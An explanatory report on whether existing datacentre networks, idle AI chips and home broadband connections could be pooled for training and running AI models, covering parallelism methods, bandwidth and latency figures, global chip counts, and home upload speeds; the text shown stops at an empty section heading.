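# Existing Datacentre Networks and Home Internet Connections as a Source of Pooled Compute for AI

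## What pooling compute means and why the links between chips matter

Pooling compute means getting computers in different places, often with different owners, to work together on one AI task. Much of the hardware already exists. Companies have filled their datacentres with AI chips and fast networks. Many homes have a graphics card, which is a smaller chip of a similar kind, and an internet connection that nobody uses at full speed for most of the day. Could someone join these computers into one large system for training or running AI models without building new sites?

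Compute can be pooled in two ways. A company such as Microsoft or Google can link datacentres it already owns over fibre it also controls. Alternatively, thousands of small datacentres or private individuals can lend spare computing power over the ordinary internet. Most people picture this second arrangement, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Either arrangement is a pool, and each participant is a peer. A peer may be a single home graphics card or a server with eight datacentre chips.

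Both versions are difficult because chips working on one model have to exchange a great deal of data, and links between buildings are much slower than links inside one.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training improves the parameters through many small, repeated adjustments.

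Each training step begins with a batch of text, which the chips run through the model's layers in order. Each layer combines its input with its own parameters and passes on an intermediate result, called activations. The final output is a guess at each next token, and the chips calculate how wrong the guess was by comparing it with the real token in the training text. They then work backwards through the layers to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, and by how much. These results make up the gradient. A short formula turns the gradient into an update, the set of changes to make to the parameters, and the step ends when the chips apply it.

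Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took roughly 235,000 of these steps by Epoch AI's calculation, each on a batch of about 63 million tokens. No single chip could do that in a reasonable time, and the model wouldn't fit on one either. At one byte per parameter it fills 671 gigabytes, while Rubin, NVIDIA's newest datacentre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory according to the company's specifications. So thousands of chips share the job. At every step they exchange parameters, gradients and activations, as *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's communication software, points out.

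The chips also have to keep pace with one another. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Pluralis Research trained a model largely on volunteers' machines, explains that ordinary training requires every copy of the model to hold identical parameters at each step. No chip can move on until the slowest has finished, and one failure stops the whole run. Interruptions are frequent even in a datacentre with identical hardware and spare machines. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Home computers add another source of interruptions, because their owners can switch them off at any moment.

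### Two ways to split the work

In data parallelism, every peer holds the whole model and works on different text. Suppose two peers split a batch of 1,000 pages evenly. The first peer calculates from its pages that a particular parameter should increase by 0.04, and the second calculates 0.02. They swap these numbers and both apply the average, 0.03, so their copies stay identical and the computing takes half as long. They must do this for every parameter at every step. With a billion parameters at four bytes each, each peer sends four gigabytes and receives four gigabytes per step, no matter how little text it has processed. Each peer also needs enough memory for the entire model.

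Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself among peers. In a four-layer model, for example, one peer might hold the first two layers and another the last two. The first peer runs a page of text through its layers, sends the activations to the second, and starts on the next page while the second peer finishes the first page. The second peer then computes the error and sends gradients back. Neither has to store more than half the model, which suits home graphics cards with little memory. The amount of traffic depends mainly on how much text is processed, and hardly at all on the total number of parameters. But the traffic is constant, and a peer sits idle if the data it needs hasn't arrived. Avraham and colleagues estimate the traffic at hundreds of megabits for each small portion of a batch.

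Data parallelism sends large messages rarely, while pipeline parallelism sends smaller ones all the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how states could check one another's AI work, follows an earlier analysis by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph in concluding that data parallelism copes better when messages take long to arrive, and pipeline parallelism when the link carries little data per second.

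Large training runs combine these two methods with others that split up individual layers. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of many specialised sub-networks (about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters). Those sub-networks sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. NVIDIA reports that it kept this traffic inside a single rack, a cabinet holding 72 chips, when training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 machines. When NVIDIA split a training run between two cities, its engineers favoured data and pipeline parallelism on the long link, because the other methods need fast exchanges too often. Avraham and colleagues chose the same two methods for training over the internet.

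### From the rack to the home

A link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second. Network companies measure it in bits and chip makers often in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a network card rated at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) moves at most 50 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's advertised figures also add the two directions together. Each of its Blackwell chips gets an advertised 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, the company's connection inside a rack, which is 900 gigabytes per second, or 7.2 terabits per second (Tbps), each way.

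Latency is the time even the smallest message takes to arrive. It hardly matters for a large file, because a gigabyte takes about two minutes to leave a typical American home and latency adds only a few hundredths of a second. But a 512-byte message leaves the same home in well under a tenth of a millisecond, so latency makes up almost all of its delivery time.

Spending more can increase bandwidth, but it does much less to reduce latency. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in Transformer's 2025 news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that data moves through fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A round trip between sites 1,000 kilometres apart therefore takes at least 10 milliseconds. NVIDIA measured 21 milliseconds on its run between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are roughly that far apart, because cables do not run straight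 and the equipment along the way adds delay. The speed of light is a constraint even inside one building. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company's Fairwater datacentre near Atlanta has two storeys because stacking the racks shortens the cables.

Delays between neighbouring chips are measured in microseconds (millionths of a second), and at this scale they depend as much on the software as on the wire. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) tested servers with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips and found that sending 512 bytes took 2 to 4 microseconds between chips in one server and 16 to 20 between servers. Tests by He and colleagues on similar machines, using other software and even smaller messages, found delays of roughly 10 to 17 microseconds within a server and 16 to 31 between servers.

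The home figures come from speed tests that people chose to run. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article on data from the testing company of that name, gives medians for all fixed-line providers in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* covers many countries. The only figure for business connections is a rough upper bound from *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey that puts ordinary local and long-distance networks below 10 Gbps.

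| Link | Bandwidth, one way | Latency | Time to send 1 gigabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a rack | 7.2 Tbps per chip | 2–4 microseconds | 1 millisecond | NVIDIA; *Demystifying NVSHMEM* |
| Between racks | 800 Gbps per chip | 16–20 microseconds | 10 milliseconds | NVIDIA; *Demystifying NVSHMEM* |
| Between datacentres | Depends on the fibre the owner has | 21 milliseconds there and back, over about 1,000 km | Varies | NVIDIA |
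| Business internet | Under 10 Gbps | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds, there and back | 0.8 seconds or more | *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*; Avraham and colleagues |
| Home download | 316 Mbps (US); 92 Mbps (worldwide, desktop) | About 35 milliseconds (worldwide, desktop) | 25 seconds; 87 seconds | IEEE ComSoc; SpeedOf.Me |
| Home upload | 68 Mbps (US); 39 Mbps (worldwide, desktop) | As for download | 2 minutes; 3.4 minutes | IEEE ComSoc; SpeedOf.Me |

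A chip in a rack can thus send data about 100,000 times as fast as the median American home. The gap is still widening with the newest chips. According to NVIDIA's specifications, Rubin has 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per chip, up from 1.8 terabytes for Blackwell. Each Rubin chip also has about 1.8 terabits per second each way to the network outside the rack.

Upload is the slower direction on a home connection, and a peer has to send as well as receive. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one exchange of gradients for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes over a home upload link of a few hundred megabits per second, while a whole training step in a datacentre takes less than a second. Most homes have slower uploads than that, though AT&T Fiber customers in the United States had a median upload speed of 309 Mbps in the second half of 2025, according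 to RCR Wireless' *Three takeaways from Ookla’s H2 2025 Connectivity Report*. Exchanging full gradients at every step is therefore impractical over home connections, and training a model this way requires sending far less data.

### Not all AI work needs the same links

Everything so far is about pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Pretraining is the hardest kind of work to pool because the peers must repeatedly reconcile their results.

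Reinforcement learning comes later and is easier to spread out. The model writes many answers to a problem, called rollouts, a program scores them, and training then makes the better ones more likely. Writing the rollouts takes up much of the chip time, and peers can do it separately and send back only text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, which the median American home uploads in about five milliseconds. But peers need fresh copies of the model as it improves, and a model of 32 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 27 minutes to download at the US median speed. Home connections download faster than they upload, though, and Epoch AI notes that the rollouts can come from a version of the model two to five steps out of date, so peers can keep writing while the next copy arrives. The step that changes the parameters still needs closely linked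 chips.

Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, involves no updates. If the model fits on one peer, that peer can answer questions without exchanging anything with the others. A home connection is ample for carrying the questions and answers.

Large models do not fit on one chip, though, and splitting them makes latency a problem. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the model before the next can start. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) say in *Every μs Matters* that a model of DeepSeek-V3's class needs at least eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips. In their test of a smaller model on four newer chips, cutting the delay of a small exchange from 11 microseconds to 2.4 made each token arrive 8.7% sooner. Suppose instead that four homes each hold a quarter of a model, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to get from one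 home to the next. Each token needs four hops, three along the chain and one back to the start, which take 80 milliseconds, not counting computation. One answer could not arrive faster than about 12 tokens a second. A patient reader may tolerate that, and the homes could work on other people's questions in the gaps, but more bandwidth would not speed up the answer.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much computing power a developer can put into one training run, which is limited partly by the electricity available at a single site. Transformer's article cites a prediction that by 2030 the largest runs will need datacentres drawing five gigawatts, about as much as New York City. If a run can span several sites, the limit becomes the total number of chips that one company, or several companies together, can supply. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that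 the world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100 chips, of which the largest single site held less than 2%.

Pooling could also affect who can train such models. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume the most powerful models will keep coming from a few large and visible places. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that splitting a run across several datacentres would not change this much, since only around a dozen companies own enough chips and the fibre between sites is hard to hide. Their argument is a good one for pooled datacentres, but it is weaker for a pool of strangers' machines, which needs no new cables and has no short list of owners. In the Pluralis system, no participant holds the complete model. Avraham and colleagues present this as a way for contributors to keep the model's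 value among themselves, but it would also leave a regulator with no obvious person to contact.

How much pooling matters depends on how large a pool could get and how well it would work. Counts of chips, graphics cards and connections set the upper limit on size, though some of the chips counted may be busy or have unwilling owners. Calculations of how much data training must move give the size of model that a given link could support without methods to reduce the traffic. Researchers have tested such methods in controlled experiments, mostly with models far smaller than the leading ones. Other evidence comes from systems that people have operated: training runs across several datacentres, training runs over the public internet, and services that run finished models on home computers. These had to cope with real failures and real owners, but few had a comparison run to show how much pooling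 reduced performance. Forecasts of future pools come last because they inherit the uncertainty of all the other evidence.

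## The networks and idle chips in large datacentres

The compute that large datacentres could add to a pool depends on how far their fast networks reach and how many of their chips are idle some of the time.

### Three layers of network

A large AI site has three layers of network, and *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes Google's version. The scale-up network joins a group of chips so tightly that they can work almost as one machine. The scale-out network joins many such groups into a cluster. A third network connects the cluster to storage and ordinary servers, and carries traffic between sites when a training run needs more than one.

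The size of the tightly joined group varies. NVIDIA's is a rack of 72 chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, a group of the newest training model, TPU 8t, has 9,600 chips and two petabytes of memory in total.

Each network layer suits a different way of splitting a model. Besides data and pipeline parallelism, developers use tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic within a single model layer among several chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that these chips must exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers use the method only over links like NVLink. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 chips. It used tensor parallelism within groups of eight chips, and only the connections inside those groups needed the fastest links.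 Eight groups formed a pipeline, and 64 copies of the pipeline worked on different text.

Distance accounts for much of the difference in speed. Chips in one rack are a metre or two apart, close enough to connect with thousands of short copper wires. Longer links need optical fibre, equipment to turn electrical signals into light, and switches, all of which cost money and use power, so each chip gets fewer long links. Links between sites also require burying or leasing a cable.

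According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 18 trays, each with four 400 Gbps ports, for a total of 28.8 Tbps. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives the figures for the GB200's successor, the GB300, and NVIDIA publishes those for the current Vera Rubin rack. The figures below compare the three racks, counting one direction only.

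| 72-chip rack | Between chips inside the rack | Out of the rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 520 Tbps | 28.8 Tbps | 18 to 1 |
| GB300 | 520 Tbps | 57.6 Tbps | 9 to 1 |
| Vera Rubin | 864 Tbps | 129.6 Tbps | 7 to 1 |

Over these generations, bandwidth out of the rack has grown by a factor of 4.5, while bandwidth inside it has grown by only two-thirds, partly because the newest rack came out slower than planned. StorageReview reported 260 terabytes per second inside the Rubin rack at its launch, counting both directions, and NVIDIA's specifications now list 216. The lower ratio of internal to external bandwidth makes it easier to spread a model over many racks in one building, but it doesn't improve the links that leave the building.

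Google's scale-out network, Virgo, can join 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 of its 9,600-chip groups. Siman-Tov and Singh give it a bisection bandwidth of up to 47 petabits per second (Pbps), or about 350 Gbps per chip. Bisection bandwidth is the total capacity of the links that would be cut if the network were split into two equal halves at its weakest point. When it is high, chips anywhere in the cluster can exchange data without queuing. Virgo has only two tiers of switches, so messages pass through fewer of them, and Google measured 40% less delay than on the previous generation when the network was otherwise empty.

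Google also advertises that up to a million of these chips can act as one cluster. A cluster of a million would need eight Virgo networks, and the traffic between them would have to travel over the outer layer.

That outer layer is Jupiter, the network Google built for its ordinary datacentre work. *Speed, scale and reliability* (Vahdat, 2024) gives its bisection bandwidth as 13.1 Pbps. This is the total for the 64 blocks a network can have, each with 512 ports of 400 Gbps, or 204.8 Tbps. With 32 blocks on each side of the cut, at most 6.6 Pbps can cross in each direction, so the 13.1 Pbps must count traffic both ways. Siman-Tov and Singh do not specify whether their figure for Virgo counts one direction or both, so any comparison with other companies' networks could be off by a factor of two.

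Google's Jupiter network had a capacity of 1.3 Pbps in 2015, which Vahdat notes was more than the estimated traffic of the entire internet at the time. Google Cloud (2022) announced a capacity of more than 6 Pbps. By 2024 Google had hundreds of Jupiter networks around the world, though some may have been smaller.

### How many AI chips there are

The December 2025 estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents is now well out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million a quarter earlier. Its figures imply about 12 million in mid-2025.

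The world's total rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates that year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying twelve million by 2.6 gives a rough updated total of about 31 million.

Quarterly sales also lead to a total of about 31 million H100-equivalents. Customers bought about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That implies roughly 5 million more in the next quarter and 6 million in the one after. Both estimates rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement shows only that the data is consistent.

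If sales kept growing at that rate, the total would approach 50 million by the end of 2026, but growth may have slowed. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, using data from January 2026, estimated that the stock was growing 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold in the most recent year. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by July, so some of the slowdown may only be a pause between generations.

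Thirty-one million H100-equivalents is a safer estimate of the computing power deployed worldwide in mid-2026 than the 44 million implied by *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). It reports that just over 60 very large sites amount to 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, while the 27% refers to deployed chips, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a reliable world total.

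Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts specialised AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, including chips waiting to be installed. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but expects this to make little difference because most of the stock is so new. Its individual estimates usually have a margin of error of about 1.5-fold in either direction.

An H100-equivalent measures peak 8-bit arithmetic, but chips with the same peak can do very different amounts of work. The Russian article reports that in Epoch AI's model, a GB300 chip can serve eight times as many requests from AI agents as an H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. Its memory and its links to other chips explain much of the difference. A pool of older chips could therefore total many H100-equivalents and still run the newest models poorly.

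Few companies would have to agree before most of this hardware could join a pool. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is about 6% of all sales up to then.

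The largest single sites are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By February 2025 it was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 200,000, and by that June it was a campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, with about 300,000. The Indiana campus had around 500,000 by the end of 2025.

### Adding up the ports

Epoch AI estimated the network capacity of a hypothetical 300-megawatt site in Illinois, part of its design for a ten-gigawatt training run. That much power supports about 1,530 GB200 racks, or 110,000 chips. At 28.8 Tbps per rack, the racks' external ports add up to about 44 Pbps, nearly as much as the figure Google gives for Virgo.

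NVIDIA estimates that 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips fit in 100 megawatts. With 1.8 Tbps of ports per chip, such a site would have 72 Pbps of external bandwidth, more than the Illinois site has, on a third of the power.

Adding up port speeds gives only an upper limit on bandwidth, because the owner may not have bought enough switches for every chip to send at full speed at once, and some ports are busy with traffic to storage or to other buildings. If 1,530 racks are split in half, one half can send at most 22 Pbps to the other.

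Estimating the world's total port bandwidth takes a few more assumptions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA had sold enough chips by the end of 2025 to fill 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. The GB200 racks would have about 780 Pbps of port bandwidth and the GB300 racks about 1,210 Pbps, or about 2,000 Pbps together. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If the other 60% had as much bandwidth per unit of computing power, the world total was about 5,000 Pbps at the end of 2025. Growth in the stock of chips would have raised it to almost 8,000 Pbps by the middle of 2026.

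The assumption about the other 60% is the weakest part of the estimate. An H100 in a typical server has its own 400 Gbps port, while a GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the computing power but the same size of port. Applying the H100's ratio of bandwidth to computing power to 31 million H100-equivalents gives about 12,000 Pbps, and applying the GB200's gives 5,000 Pbps. The total is therefore on the order of 10,000 Pbps, or ten exabits per second, and a more precise figure isn't justified.

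No single job could use that total, because it is the sum of many separate networks. The ports in a Virginia datacentre connect its racks to one another, and a chip in Oregon cannot use them. Each network is very fast, but a pool can use that speed only within each site.

### Between sites

The links between datacentres have much less bandwidth. Epoch AI notes that MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry 200 Tbps in total. Seven GB200 racks or two Rubin racks have enough external port bandwidth to fill it. The hypothetical Illinois site has as much port bandwidth as 220 such cables.

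Cables on land have the advantage that an owner can lay many fibres at once. Epoch AI assumes that each pair of fibres, one for each direction, carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps, or 51.2 Tbps. One pair is therefore enough for fewer than two GB200 racks at full speed, and it would take about 860 pairs to carry everything the Illinois site's ports could send.

Google's runs across several regions show that training needs far less traffic between sites than that, because the groups of chips that exchange the most data can stay within one building. But the sites still need enough fibre for the training method, and a pool of unrelated datacentres is limited to the internet connections each one has bought. If the Illinois site had an ordinary 10 Gbps business connection, it could send out less than one four-millionth of what its ports can move internally.

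A pool of datacentres would have very fast networks within each site and slow links between sites. Adding chips to a site worsens this mismatch unless its links to other sites also get faster. It is therefore more useful for a pool's operator to compare the speed of those links with the computing power at each end. The high bandwidth inside each site matters mainly because it lets the site act as a single powerful peer.

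### Servers without AI chips

Cloud companies also run millions of servers with general-purpose processors and no AI chips. Vahdat describes more than 100,000 of them on a single Jupiter network. Could a pool use them?

Ordinary servers would add little computing power. If each does a fiftieth of the useful work of an H100, and Google has 200 networks with 100,000 servers on each, its 20 million servers would be worth 400,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1% of the world's AI chips. That server count is probably generous. The result depends heavily on the first assumption, because some recent server processors have special circuits for AI arithmetic. If the true ratio were a tenth, the same servers would be worth 2 million H100-equivalents, which is still only around 6% of the total, even if one of the world's largest fleets did no other work.

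Their networks help even less. A total of 13.1 Pbps spread over 100,000 servers gives each about 130 Gbps. That is more than three times the 40 Gbps that Google's servers had in 2015, but a third of the bandwidth one GB200 chip has outside its rack. Arithmetic speed limits training on these servers well before bandwidth does, so a faster network would not speed it up much.

The owner also cannot simply use the spare network capacity for its AI chips. Siman-Tov and Singh explain that AI training sends traffic in synchronised bursts lasting milliseconds, which fill the switch buffers. Google built Virgo as a separate network for this reason and kept Jupiter for storage, ordinary computing and traffic between sites.

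Ordinary servers are more useful in supporting roles. They can prepare training text, store copies of a model, and run the programs that score rollouts in reinforcement learning. These jobs need little communication, and giving them to ordinary servers leaves the AI chips free for work that only they do well.

### Chips that are bought but not yet running

A chip can count as idle when it has no job, when its job is waiting for something, or when it is working but much of its capacity is unused. A pool could use only some of these kinds of idle capacity. The companies that own most of the chips publish little about how much of each kind they have, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

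The largest visible gap is between chips sold and chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The remaining 4 to 8 million were in crates, in half-built halls, or waiting for power. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it said it took weeks.

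Chips without electricity and cooling cannot compute, so they could not join a pool. A careless comparison of the chips the world owns with the chips it uses might still include them, and there are enough of them to distort the result.

Chips outside the leading AI companies are also in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million then running. Outside these laboratories, Meta's recommendation systems choose the posts in people's feeds, smaller companies train and run their own models, and about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. A pool would have to outbid these users for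 their chips.

### Chips without a job

Cloud companies sell some of their unallocated capacity on spot markets. Customers pay less than the normal price, but the company can take the machine back at short notice, often within a couple of minutes. Spot markets are the nearest thing to an open pool of idle datacentre chips, so their size and prices would be good evidence of how many chips are idle.

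Renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the increase to rapid growth in demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, an interview with Lennart Heim, mentions developers who complained of tighter limits on their use of AI services. The price rise suggests that few unallocated chips were available for pools, since owners would have had a strong reason to rent out spare chips before prices rose that far.

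Colossus 1 also found a renter, although it opened in 2024 and its equipment was not the newest. Anthropic, a direct competitor of the site's owner, agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, the full price is at most about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, and the true figure is lower because the deal includes more chips. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual rate.

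Chips can sit idle even while prices rise. Contracts run for months or years, and a customer may leave reserved chips unused without offering them to anyone. Prices also reflect only the chips on the market, and the five biggest owners keep many of theirs for internal use. Still, anyone hoping to gather unallocated chips cheaply would be bidding against the richest AI companies.

### Chips that wait

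A chip assigned to a job can still sit idle, because in ordinary training every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Llama 3 405B's training run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If each interruption had stopped the run for ten minutes, a figure used only for illustration, each of the 16,384 chips would have lost about 70 hours, or 5% of the time. To limit such delays, Google now monitors its networks at intervals of less than a millisecond to find machines that have slowed down or stopped responding.

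Chips that serve models to users sit idle for a different reason. People ask more questions at some hours than at others, and a company that wants to answer quickly has to keep enough chips ready for the busy hours.

Epoch AI's comparison of supply and demand suggests that large datacentres might have spare capacity, though its bounds are very wide. It calculated that at the end of 2025 the world's GB200 and GB300 racks, running the large open model Kimi K2.6, could have generated between 500 million tokens a second for requests with 128,000 input tokens and 20 billion for requests with 8,000. By one outside estimate, all AI providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. So for short and medium-length requests, the newest racks could have handled all of this demand.

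The racks were not necessarily idle, because the same chips were also being used for research and to train new models, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those 5 billion tokens were. Any spare capacity may also be temporary, since token use has grown about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve it has grown about 3.4-fold. Companies can fill quiet hours with their own training or research, which is easier than lending the chips to strangers.

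### Chips that work below their peak

Busy chips rarely come close to the arithmetic speed in their specifications. In its analysis of a ten-gigawatt training run, Epoch AI assumed that 30% of the chips' peak FLOP would go into useful training, even in a run it expected to work well. Chips lose the other 70% while they fetch numbers from memory, exchange data with other chips, or do arithmetic that the standard count of useful work leaves out.

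When a rack runs a finished model, it does most of its arithmetic while reading the user's question, because it can process all the question's tokens at once. Writing the answer is limited mainly by memory speed, which leaves arithmetic capacity unused. For every new token, the rack has to read the model's parameters again, along with the data it has stored about the conversation so far.

Epoch AI calculated the arithmetic and memory traffic times for one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens in each question and 1,000 in each answer. If the rack serves *B* users at once, one round of questions and answers takes about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of memory traffic. The two can overlap, so the round takes as long as the longer one. With 200 users, the arithmetic takes 300 milliseconds and the memory traffic 969, so the arithmetic circuits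 are idle about 69% of the time. The two take equally long at about 870 users.

Those are ideal figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real tests and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and about 30% of their peak memory rate when memory was. The Russian article reports that a newer AI model, Kimi K3, reached roughly half the throughput that Epoch AI had predicted when run on a GB300 rack.

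This waste is probably large, but a pool can use little of it, even when a rack runs at only 30% of its peak FLOP. A second job on the same rack would need the memory channel that the first job is already saturating, and space in memory that is full of the first job's model. The owner can recover some of the loss by serving more users at once or using better software, and gets the benefit directly.

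### Whether idle time comes in usable pieces

Even if only a small share of chips were idle, they would provide a lot of computing power. If sales by the middle of 2026 were 31 million H100-equivalents and installation took three months, about 25 million were running. If a hypothetical 5% of those were idle, that would be 1.25 million, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Whether they could train a large model would depend on where they were and how long they stayed idle.

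Seventy-two idle chips can exchange data at 7.2 Tbps each if they share one GB200 rack, but at only 400 Gbps each, one-eighteenth as much, if they are scattered over 72 racks. The scattered chips cannot run the kinds of parallelism that need NVLink, though they would work for small models or many separate small jobs. A large mixture-of-experts model needs whole racks, so scattered idle chips provide much less usable compute than their number suggests.

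Slow connections also make short idle periods hard to use. A peer that joins a training run first needs a copy of the model. A GB200 rack with its ports running at full speed could receive DeepSeek-V3, at 671 gigabytes, in about a fifth of a second, so a company could in principle use gaps of a few minutes between its own jobs. Over a 10 Gbps business connection, the same copy takes nine minutes, which would use up most of a ten-minute gap. A spot machine given two minutes' warning before shutdown could send only 150 gigabytes over that connection, less than a quarter of the model, so the pool would have to keep copies elsewhere or lose the machine's recent work.

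These obstacles are smallest for a company that pools its own chips. It knows when each rack will come free, has fast links from the rack to its storage, and does not need to buy the capacity from anyone else. Google's researchers are pursuing this with Decoupled DiLoCo, which trains a model on separate groups of chips, so that one group can fail or fall behind without stopping the others. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, describes it as a way to use idle capacity at remote facilities over the standard networks that already connect them. He expects it to supplement the largest purpose-built clusters, which the most tightly coupled training will still need.

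## Home internet connections and the computers behind them

A graphics card in a home computer has to send everything through the household's slow internet connection, because it has no fast local network to use instead.

### Lines and speeds

*Q1 2026 Broadband Subscribers* (Stanke, 2026) counts 1.591 billion fixed broadband subscriptions across 124 countries, about 4% more than a year earlier. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports 20 fixed subscriptions for every 100 people, or about 1.64 billion, in *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025). Most lines serve a whole household, so there are far fewer lines than the 6.3 billion people ITU (2026) estimates are online.

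High-income countries have 39 home internet connections per 100 people, while low-income countries have 0.6. China has nearly 700 million connections, or 44% of the world total.

According to Stanke, 73.93% of subscribers now have fibre to the home or building, and that share is still rising. China accounts for much of that. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, fibre's share was only 51% in 2025 (Gibson, 2026, *AI, cloud, connected devices drive broadband demand across OECD*).

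The testing company Ookla is the most widely used source for internet speeds. ISPreview's *2025 vs 2024* (2025), a yearly review of Ookla's data by a British broadband news site, gives a world median of 107 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads in November 2025. Both had risen by 13% in a year. In September 2026, Ookla's country figures ranged from 5.75 Mbps in Afghanistan to 476 Mbps in Singapore, according to Report's *Average broadband internet speed in Azerbaijan rises nearly 11%* (2026).

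SpeedOf.Me reports a much lower world median download speed of 33.9 Mbps, and ISPreview (2026) gives its upload figure as 19.9 Mbps. Ookla's test opens several connections at once to a server that is often inside the customer's own provider's network, while SpeedOf.Me uses one connection to an independent server elsewhere on the internet. Peers in a pool would mostly belong to different providers, which is closer to SpeedOf.Me's test, but pooling software can open many connections at once, as Ookla's test does. A pool's speed would probably be somewhere between the two.

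In China, Ookla's median was 206 Mbps and SpeedOf.Me's was 2.3 Mbps. SpeedOf.Me says its results are lower where it has no server nearby or where a country restricts its international links. A pool wholly inside China could have excellent connections, but one that combined Chinese homes with homes abroad might get almost nothing from the Chinese lines, which make up 44% of the world's total.

### Why upload is the limit

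Households download much more than they upload, and providers have built their networks to favour downloads. A cable network carries both directions on different frequencies of the same wire, and operators have traditionally given most of the frequencies to downloads. Home wireless services are even more lopsided. IEEE ComSoc reports that T-Mobile's had median speeds of 222.7 Mbps down and 18.1 Mbps up in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, and that was the best upload speed of the three large providers. In 48 states, fewer than 40% of people who tested a home wireless service got 100 Mbps down and 20 Mbps up, the US Federal Communications Commission's minimum for broadband.

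Fibre has less of this problem. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* (2026) gives median speeds of 375 Mbps down and 321 Mbps up for AT&T Fiber in the first half of 2026. One AT&T Fiber home can therefore upload as much data as 18 T-Mobile wireless homes, even though its downloads are less than twice as fast. A pool choosing peers by their connections would do well to ignore download speed.

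### Why the speeds do not add up

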